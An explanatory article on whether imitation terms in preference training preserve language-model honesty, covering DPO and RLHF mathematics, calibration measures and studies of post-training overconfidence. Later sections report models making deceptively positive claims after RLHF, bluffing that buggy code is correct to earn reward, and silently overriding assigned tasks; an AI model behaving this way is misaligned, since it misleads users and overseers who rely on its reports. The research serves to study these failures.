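# Anchoring preference training to demonstrations: does it keep language models honest?

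## Preference training, demonstrations and three measures of honesty

Developers usually train a conversational language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are written examples of the answers its developers want. In preference training, it learns from comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Some developers continue part of SFT during preference training by adding a term to the training objective that rewards imitating good answers. The effect of this term on the model's honesty depends on how the objective works and on how honesty is defined.

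*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on popular misconceptions. One of its questions is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered that you may develop arthritis, which is a common but false belief. We call this answer B. Answer A is that nothing much happens and the habit does not cause arthritis. Both claims appear many times in the text used to pretrain a model, and the model gives each some probability. Lin and colleagues call an answer like B an "imitative falsehood", a false statement that the training text makes likely. Predicting that text better does not remove such falsehoods. When several sizes of GPT-3 were asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest only repeated that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

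Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty for developers in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. The later stages of training are meant to select from what a pretrained model could say.

### From demonstrations to preferences

Suppose a developer writes out answer A as a demonstration. SFT lowers this loss:

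$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstration, $T$ is its length in tokens, $y_t$ is the token in position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The probabilities the model assigns are written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.1 adds 2.30, so tokens given low probability influence training most. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that minimising this loss over a whole dataset amounts to matching the model's distribution to that of the data. If 70% of the demonstrations for the knuckle question gave answer A and 30% gave answer B, a model that fitted them perfectly would give A 70% of the time.

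Writing a demonstration takes more work than comparing two finished answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both methods to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the SFT data held roughly 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking yielded several preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser).

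To learn from such pairs one needs a theory of how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". With equal scores the choice is a coin toss. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Developers do not know the scores, so they train a second network, the reward model, to supply them. It minimises

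$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the preference pairs. The loss is small when the reward model scores the winners well above the losers.

Truthfulness affects these formulas only to the extent that raters reward it. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to prioritize helpfulness during training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which is respectable for such a task, but a different rater would still have reversed the label on many pairs.

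Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the language model to score well with the reward model. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first part is the average reward of answers that the model generates. The second is the KL penalty. Its reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the model in training, so it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling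 those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution. The optimal model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers, that the reference model gives A 40% and B 60%, and that A's reward is higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal model gives A 83%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A more than 99.9%. The reward gap and the developer's choice of $\beta$ raise A's probability without any change in the strength of the evidence about knuckles.

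Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same solution without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the optimal model $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the language model itself:

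$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta$ measures how much more, or less, probable a response has become since training began. At the start both ratios are 1 and every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The loss can fall even when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further. Researchers call this effect likelihood displacement.

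### Adding the imitation term

The remedy at issue puts the SFT loss back in:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{im}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{im}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is a preference loss such as DPO's. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{im}}$ is the imitation term, averaged over the answers $y$ that the developer has chosen for imitation, and the imitation weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. At $\lambda = 0$ only preference training remains. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses this same form, a preference loss plus an SFT loss, and the imitated text can be either the preferred responses in the dataset or answers from the initial model. When the preferred responses are imitated in the knuckle question, the DPO part rewards raising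 A's probability relative to B's, and the imitation part rewards making A probable regardless of B.

The imitation term is easily confused with the KL penalty and with imitation done entirely before preference training. The KL penalty also keeps a model near its starting point, but it acts on the answers the model now generates, whereas the imitation term raises the probability of particular texts, whether or not the starting model would have written them. As an example of earlier imitation, when no SFT model is available for the data, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model on the preferred responses and then run DPO from there. This training uses the same gradients as the imitation term, but it stops before preference training begins.

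Supporters of the added term have a plausible case that it makes the model more honest, since SFT fits the frequencies in the data while preference training maximizes a score, but the demonstrations can themselves be wrong. A rater may also prefer a response because of the false claim in it. If the rater believes that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, B wins the pair, and both parts of the total loss push the model towards B.

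### What "honesty" covers

That last case shows why the word needs some care. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate three properties that everyday speech runs together. A system is honest if it states only what it believes. It is truthful if it states only, or almost only, what is true, and undeluded if what it believes is true. They give the example of a company spokesperson who tells the public something she believes and her colleagues know to be false. She has been honest, and her statement is untrue. (One might still say that the company lied.)

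Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this distinction into a test. They count a model as lying when it says something that contradicts its belief, intending the listener to accept it, and as inaccurate when the belief itself is false. Because it is disputed whether language models have beliefs, they define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. They first pressure the model to say something false about a fact, for instance by having it write publicity material, then ask neutral questions about the same fact and compare the answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

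In the earlier example, the rater sincerely believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If B's reward is higher by 1, the arithmetic above, still with $\beta = 0.5$, takes B from 60% to 92%. The trained model gives answer B both to a neutral question and under pressure. Its statement matches its belief, so by Ren and colleagues' definitions it is inaccurate but does not lie. If training changed the model less thoroughly, so that its answers to related questions about joints still contradicted B, they would class it as having no consistent belief, which they do not count as lying either. A test for lying would therefore miss the error in both cases, and finding it requires comparing the answer with the facts.

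Evans and colleagues raise another objection to relying on strict honesty alone. If training rewards a system both for stating a falsehood and for saying what it believes, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness rather than honesty because they could not read a model's beliefs.

Much of the field uses "honest" more loosely. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ask of an honest assistant that it give accurate information, that it be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and that it be candid about its own abilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) likewise treats honesty as an umbrella term. Three things under the umbrella matter for the imitation term, and none of them is honesty in the strict sense:

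- Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right.
- Truthfulness is not asserting falsehoods, popular misconceptions included.
- Factual recall is giving correct answers from what the model learned in pretraining.

A model that declined every question would be perfectly truthful but would recall nothing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time. Three in ten of that model's answers would still be false.

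### Putting numbers on confidence

Measuring calibration requires a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. One can get the confidence by multiplying together the probabilities of the answer's tokens, asking the model to state a percentage, or reading its hedges and refusals as signs of doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly on another. For open questions, Xie and colleagues let the model answer, ask it whether the answer is correct, and compute its confidence as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

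The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

There are $n$ answers in $M$ groups. The $m$-th group, $B_m$, contains $|B_m|$ answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of those answers that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the group's average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

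Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.90, and 45 of those answers are right, an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.55, and 24 are right, an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE weights each gap by its share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second. With all 100 answers in a single group, the average confidence is 0.76 and the accuracy is 0.69, so the ECE falls to 0.07 because the two errors partly cancel. Since grouping the same answers differently can change the ECE, it is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers drew the groups.

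A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The model in the example scores a poor 0.58 because it sounds sure on 45 of its 69 right answers but also on 15 of its 31 wrong ones.

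A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. In the table, the 100 answers stay the same and only the confidence in them changes.

| Confidence on the 60 and the 40 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.223 |
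| 0.75 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 |
| 0.69 on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |

Correcting the confidence numbers removes the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the average accuracy also brings ECE to zero, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score differs only slightly between the two cases. A fall in ECE after training is therefore an improvement only if AUROC has not fallen too. The practical worry about preference training is overconfidence like that in the first row. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that high-confidence factual errors increase by a factor of 10 to 35 after post-training (the stages that follow pretraining).

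### Counting errors and silences

The hallucination rate is the share of answers that contain a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Its exact meaning depends on the task. Ouyang and colleagues measured it on "closed-domain" tasks such as summarising a document, where anything absent from the document counts as made up. They found a rate of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. On open questions, answers are checked against facts about the world, and the rate also depends on the choice of denominator.

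A model can also abstain, which means saying "I don't know" or something equivalent instead of answering. The abstention rate is the share of questions on which it does so. If the model in the example abstains on the 40 answers it is least confident in, its abstention rate rises from zero to 40%. Its false statements drop from 31 to 15, so its hallucination rate falls from 31% to 15% of all questions, or to 25% of the questions it attempts. Its correct answers also drop, from 69 to 45. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. A hallucination rate reported without an abstention rate doesn't show that the model made fewer false statements by answering fewer questions.

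Three benchmarks recur in this research. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with 817 questions, in 38 categories, that can lead a model to repeat a popular misconception. TriviaQA and PopQA test factual recall when the model has no documents to consult. *TriviaQA* (2017), by Joshi, Choi and colleagues, collected 95,000 question-and-answer pairs written by quiz enthusiasts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, which has 14,000 questions about subjects from the obscure to the famous.

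TruthfulQA and TriviaQA treat non-answers in opposite ways. On TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always said it would get a perfect truthfulness score. To guard against this, they also judge whether an answer is informative. Their best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. Tests of recall such as TriviaQA favor guessing instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Training that makes a model more cautious may therefore raise its TruthfulQA score and lower its TriviaQA score without changing how much information the model has stored.

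### When one measure rises and another falls

In Xie and colleagues' results, the model with better recall was worse calibrated on TriviaQA without documents. GLM4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, answered 60.5% of questions correctly, against 54.2% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. But its ECE was higher (0.315 against 0.255) and its AUROC lower (0.748 against 0.829), so its confidence was a worse guide to which of its answers to trust. On classification tasks, where confidence came straight from the label probabilities, GLM4-9B was the better calibrated of the two, so a single number cannot describe a model's calibration.

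Recall can also improve while truthfulness declines. On PopQA, larger models of the GPT-3 era recalled more, but nearly all of the improvement was on well-known subjects, and the strongest version of GPT-3 answered only 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly. On TruthfulQA, larger models of the same period did worse than smaller ones because they had also learned common misconceptions better. Ren and colleagues note that the TruthfulQA trend has since reversed in still larger models. A rising TruthfulQA score may now reflect greater knowledge as much as any change in how readily a model repeats common claims.

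This sort of loss is called an alignment tax, meaning ability that a model loses as a side effect of training it to behave as people want. Askell and colleagues discussed it early on and found that the effect can be a loss or a gain. They gave their models programming problems preceded by a long prompt of example conversations, all polite and accurate. The small models did worse with the prompt, and those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF itself lowered scores on reading comprehension, commonsense inference and French-to-English translation. They recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text, which is similar to the imitation term, and the contractors liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without those updates.

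Alignment can weaken a model's other abilities, including factual recall, and a truthfulness score will not necessarily show the loss. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), strengthening alignment in the open model Qwen2.5-7B raised its TruthfulQA score from 56.4 to 61.1, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.2 to 65.5. Llama3.1-8B's TruthfulQA score rose more, from 54.3 to 61.1, while its mathematics score fell by only about two points. A developer who ran only TruthfulQA would have counted both as successes and could not have told which model had lost more mathematical ability.

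## What preference training does to honesty without the term

Researchers have suspected that RLHF makes models less well calibrated for nearly as long as it has been used in chatbots. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, trace this suspicion to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and to OpenAI's technical report on its 2023 model GPT-4. In their account, pretrained or "base" models are fairly well calibrated and get worse after RLHF. Developers have published few such measurements since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The detailed evidence comes from smaller open models, whose developers release versions from before and after post-training.

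### Confident errors in five pairs of models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues compared five base models with their "instruct" versions, which have been through all of post-training. All ten models answered 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so that long answers would not score lower just for being long. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a confidence of 0.992.

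The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the instruct models made between 560 and 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262 and accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6%. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors by hand and confirmed that 493 were plainly false, so mistakes in the automatic marking do not explain the increase.

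These multiples exaggerate the loss of calibration, because the instruct models also gave far more correct answers with high confidence. Of the answers LLaMA-3.1-8B gave with a confidence of at least 0.95, 2.6% were wrong before post-training and 10.7% after it. Across the five pairs, this share rose from 3–4% to between about 10% and 25%, an increase that someone who trusted only the most confident answers would still notice.

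The paper's accuracy results contradict each other. Accuracy falls in all five pairs in the main results, but an appendix that splits the same questions by benchmark shows LLaMA-3.1-8B rising from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA, and the other models listed there improve too. Confident errors and ECE increase in both sets of results, so the finding that calibration worsens still holds, but the paper doesn't establish whether post-training reduces factual recall.

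Comparing the five pairs of base and instruct models also cannot show which stage of post-training caused the damage, because it reveals only the combined effect of all the stages.

### SFT narrows the model's uncertainty first

Huang and colleagues separated the stages by running the same questions on TÜLU 3, an open model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length cannot explain the results.

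Besides counting confident errors, the researchers measured entropy and margin at the first token of the answer. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and it is zero when one token has all of it. The margin is the gap between the raw scores of the two most likely tokens. A margin of 1.26 makes the most likely token 3.5 times as probable as the runner-up, and a margin of 2.02 makes it 7.5 times as probable. The third column of the table follows from the researchers' figures for right and wrong answers at 0.95 or above.

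| Checkpoint after | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 4% | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.94 | 2.02 |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gave with 95% confidence. The base model stays within that limit, but the SFT model already exceeds it. DPO added the largest number of confident errors, but SFT raised the error rate among confident answers at least as much as DPO did and reduced entropy more.

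SFT helped remove the base model's uncertainty, which is a problem for the case for an imitation term, since that term is the SFT loss under another name. Huang and colleagues blame the loss itself, because each demonstration gives one correct next token and any probability the model leaves on alternatives adds to the loss. Supporters of imitation answer that the loss fits the frequencies in the data, but this protects calibration only if the demonstrations vary as much as the model ought to be unsure. Neither side has a direct test here, because nobody added an imitation term during TÜLU's DPO stage. The term might still slow the widening of margins, but it should not be expected to restore the base model's uncertainty.

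A second series, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, is weaker evidence than TÜLU. With the confidence threshold at 0.95, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall after SFT is not good evidence for imitation, because the SFT model had begun to answer in sentences of 10 to 12 tokens, and the ordinary words in a sentence have plausible alternatives that pull the average probability below 0.95. With the threshold at 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, more than the base model's 1,341. First-token entropy had already dropped from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT, and DPO lowered it to 0.70. That last figure may partly reflect certainty about how to begin a sentence rather than about the fact, because Zephyr's answers averaged 29 tokens or more and the first token would often be a word like "The".

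*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found a similar division for a different failing. It measures how often models silently override the task they were given, rather than whether their statements are true. With safety data removed, SFT added 8.7 percentage points to the gap and DPO added another 11.5. RLVR did not repair the gap in any of the model families.

### Ten passes of DPO, and a bound on the margin

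The DPO loss depends on $\Delta_\theta = \log\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)$, the margin by which training has favored the preferred response over the rejected one. The gradient with respect to this margin is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)$, which is negative for every finite $\Delta_\theta$, so widening the margin always lowers the loss further, however large the margin already is. Huang and colleagues argue that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, it can lower the loss only by increasing its confidence in whichever answer was preferred.

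The argument is right about the direction of the pressure but doesn't establish its size. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)$ falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.022 once $\beta\Delta_\theta$ reaches 3.8, so a pair that the model has learned well has little further effect on it. Whether the remaining pressure matters depends on how long training lasts. SFT on a single fixed demonstration has no finite stopping point either, since its loss reaches zero only when the demonstration has probability 1.

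The proposed fix, bounded dynamic margin DPO, puts a ceiling on the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDM}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta_\theta,\; M_{\max})\big)\Big], \qquad M_{\max} = M_0\,\exp\!\Big(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\log|V|}\Big)$$

$H_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's first-token entropy for the prompt, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $M_0$ and $\gamma$ are settings, here 3.8 and 1. Once a pair reaches its ceiling, the loss goes flat and the pair stops affecting the model. The ceiling is lower for prompts where the reference model's first token was less certain. For Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the ceiling is 3.8 at zero entropy and about 2.8 at an entropy of 3.

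Huang and colleagues tested both losses over ten epochs (passes through the data) on 3,000 preference pairs, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Epoch | Loss | Accuracy | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 |
| 1 | Bounded DPO | 47.6% | 1,591 | 0.279 |
| 8 | DPO | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 |
| 8 | Bounded DPO | 47.6% | 1,559 | 0.332 |
| 10 | DPO | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 |
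| 10 | Bounded DPO | 47.6% | 1,480 | 0.363 |

At epoch 8 the bound had prevented 850 confident errors, or 35%, and it kept accuracy level while ordinary DPO lost nearly four points. It did not keep the model calibrated. ECE under the bound still rose from 0.279 to 0.363, so the model became more overconfident overall even as errors above the 0.95 line became rarer. (Ordinary DPO shows the same split between epochs 8 and 10, when confident errors fell and ECE got worse.)

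The run is more a stress test than an example of normal practice. Mistral-7B-Instruct made 1,615 confident errors before this DPO training, and the first epoch added 15. Loosening the tie to the reference model had a larger effect, with the total reaching 1,701 after one epoch when $\beta$ was 0.05 instead of 0.10. When the researchers started from SFT models instead, one epoch with the bound gave 5% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO for Mistral-7B and 11% fewer for LLaMA-3-8B. A developer who trains for one epoch at a moderate $\beta$ therefore has far fewer added errors to correct than the headline result suggests.

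### Truthfulness after RLHF

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested a separate question, whether RLHF also makes a model assert more falsehoods, with a measurement at each stage of training. They used four base models: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on the preferred responses from about 100,000 preference pairs in a dataset that Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants. They then ran either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF, starting from the same SFT model.

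On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by 25% on average across the models and both algorithms. The figure appears to be relative. If so, models scoring not far above chance, which is 20% to 25% with four or five options, lost perhaps five to eight points. More importantly here, most of the drop came from SFT, which trained the models to imitate preferred responses, a common choice of text for the imitation term.

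The toxicity results in the same study suggest how this can happen. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell after PPO or DPO. Li and colleagues explain that 5.7% of the preferred responses were themselves highly toxic, and SFT trains the model to imitate whatever its demonstrations contain. The rejected responses were worse, at 8.6%, so a loss that compares the two pushes the model away from toxicity. These changes were all small and probably within the margin of error, but the same reasoning applies to false statements. If preferred responses are wrong less often than rejected ones, PPO or DPO can reduce false statements even when SFT increases them.

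Preference training doesn't necessarily make models less truthful. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* found that TruthfulQA scores rose as alignment got stronger. Li and colleagues used small models from 2023 and one dataset that didn't focus on factual accuracy, so their result is best read as showing what happens when raters aren't asked to consider truth.

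*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to measuring honesty in the strict sense, because it compares a model's claims with its beliefs. When the truth was unknown, the model made a deceptively positive claim 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the truth was unfavorable, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. These changes are much larger than any on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions and would be unlikely to catch them. After RLHF, models asserted claims more often, especially claims they had little belief in, so a lack of information doesn't explain the changes well.

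### Overconfidence from checkable rewards

Models may become more confident because raters like a confident tone, but confidence also rises in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker replaces the raters. The usual RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each with the checker, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

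In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American school competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by a version of ECE that counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

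Their explanation is that the reward depends only on the total probability of right answers, and they offer a proof that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single answer. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that divided its probability among several correct answers would earn the same reward. The weaker claim, that RLVR does nothing to prevent a collapse onto one answer, is true and may be enough to explain what happened.

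ECE can fall simply because accuracy has risen towards a fixed high confidence, so Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, looked at ranking instead. They sampled several answers to each question, computed AUROC within the question, and found that it got steadily worse as GRPO raised accuracy. They propose that this happens because GRPO's update amounts to a linear loss on the difference in confidence between a right and a wrong answer. A linear loss pushes just as hard on a pair already in the right order as on one in the wrong order, so the training can go to easy questions while confident mistakes remain.

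They replaced it with a logistic loss, which gives the most weight to pairs ranked in the wrong order. On mathematics benchmarks, this improved calibration by up to 15% over GRPO at similar or better accuracy. The new loss has the same form as DPO's without the reference model, except that the winner of each pair is a correct answer and the loser a wrong one. It also doesn't limit the margin. Unbounded margins therefore don't in themselves harm ranking, and much depends on whether the preferred answer is true.

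Models may also learn to bluff by calling buggy code correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a piece of code was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, and received a reward of $r$ if the input worked. The answer "correct" received $b$ without any check. If a fraction $p$ of the model's attempts to show a bug succeed, honesty about buggy programs earns more reward on average than bluffing when $pr > b$. One of their code models succeeded 73.5% of the time, so $r$ had to be at least 1.36 times $b$.

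This rule predicted the outcomes well. In seven sets of experiments, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in bluffing, and most runs well below 1 did. Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a different problem. When $pr/b$ was 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov worked with models of up to about four billion parameters on narrow tasks, but their causal evidence is stronger than any comparison of released models because they varied the payoffs and saw behavior change in response.

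The same arithmetic applies to abstention. Suppose the reward is $b$ for "I don't know", $r$ for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below $b/r$. Ordinary RLVR sets $b$ to zero, which favors guessing, just as tests of recall do. *KARL* (2026) describes standard RLVR as making models more confident and less likely to abstain, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes models that invent a missing premise to complete an answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

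### How much the prompt, abstention and the measure explain

Instruct models differ from base models in both their training and how people prompt them. Prompts for instruct models use a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Huang and colleagues tested three instruct models with and without the template. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 1,630 as an instruct model with the template, and 864 without it. In the same order, the counts were 18, 637 and 108 for LLaMA-3-8B, and 92, 924 and 378 for Qwen3-8B.

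Removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase in overconfidence in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. These counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that changes in the weights account for most of the increase. The prompt may also explain part of what remains, because the base models' prompts included two solved examples before each question and the instruct models' template-free prompts had none. Even without the template, though, confident errors were 4 to 14 times as common in the instruct models as in the base models.

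Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving base and instruct models the same prompt. They tested six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Post-training alone raised ECE by an average of 0.131 and accuracy by 3.7 points. The template added 0.027 to ECE, about a sixth of the total increase. The prompt thus explains much of the effect when a model has to recall a name, but little of it when the model picks from four options. It doesn't explain all of the overconfidence in either setting, which leaves some to attribute to training.

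Lost abstentions can account for a large share of some models' errors. The prompt in *The Alignment Paradox* asked for "only the entity name", which gave models no way to express doubt. In a follow-up on balanced sets of confident right and wrong answers, the researchers told the models to say "I do not know" if they weren't sure. Qwen3-8B then avoided 75% of its confident errors but lost about a third of its right answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct, LLaMA-3.1-8B and the DPO version of TÜLU 3 avoided only 8%, 5% and 18%, so a lack of permission to abstain doesn't explain most of their confident errors.

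The choice of confidence measure changes the size of the effect but rarely its direction. *The Alignment Paradox* uses the geometric mean of token probabilities, so "95% confidence" in a four-token answer corresponds to a probability of only 0.81 for the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated their test with three other measures: the probability of "true" when the model is asked whether an answer is right, a stated percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The instruct model was worse calibrated than its base model on every measure in all six cases.

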